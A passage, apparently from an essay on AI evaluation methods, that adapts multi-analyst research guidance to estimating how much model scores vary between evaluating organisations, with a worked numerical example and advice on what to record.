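- The organisations don't discuss their methods until all of them have submitted a first result. Otherwise some of their agreement may be imitation.
- Each submits its code, its result, its verdict and an explanation of how the verdict follows from the result. Someone else then reruns the code.
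- The final report lists every withdrawn or omitted result with the reason. Organisations are most likely to withdraw results that look odd, so leaving these out without a record would make τ look too small.

The guidance also suggests that, when data are confidential, the organisers give analysts simulated data to write their code on and then run the code on the real data themselves. An AI developer could similarly let evaluators build their tests on a released model and then run the tests itself on an internal one, although the evaluators would have to trust the developer to run them faithfully.

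The guidance was written for data analysis and does not cover some things that AI evaluators need to record. The most important is the score from each run, because evaluators cannot estimate r from a single average. They should also keep the result for each question, the exact versions of the model, scaffold and judge, the limits on each attempt, and any excluded runs. Current practice is far from this. Reuel and colleagues compared public documentation with their own reporting framework, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice, and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields filled in.

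Suppose three organisations score a model at 66, 70 and 73 on the same questions, and their repeated runs give an r of 1 point. The variance of the three scores is 12.3. Subtracting 1² leaves 11.3, so τ is about 3.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 22 points.

Aczel and colleagues say that one extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. They cite two papers in the journal *Surgery* that used the same records but reached opposite conclusions about whether a retrieval bag prevents infections after an appendix operation. They add that measuring how much results vary takes many more analysts. With 21 organisations, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their scores would run from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the observed value.

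Hardly any model will have 21 independent evaluators. Ten groups of three organisations, each testing a different model, could estimate τ about as precisely if no organisation belonged to two groups and τ were similar for all ten models. Having the same three organisations test all ten models would be easier to arrange but much less informative about τ, because if an organisation's scaffold raises one model's score, it will probably raise the others' too.
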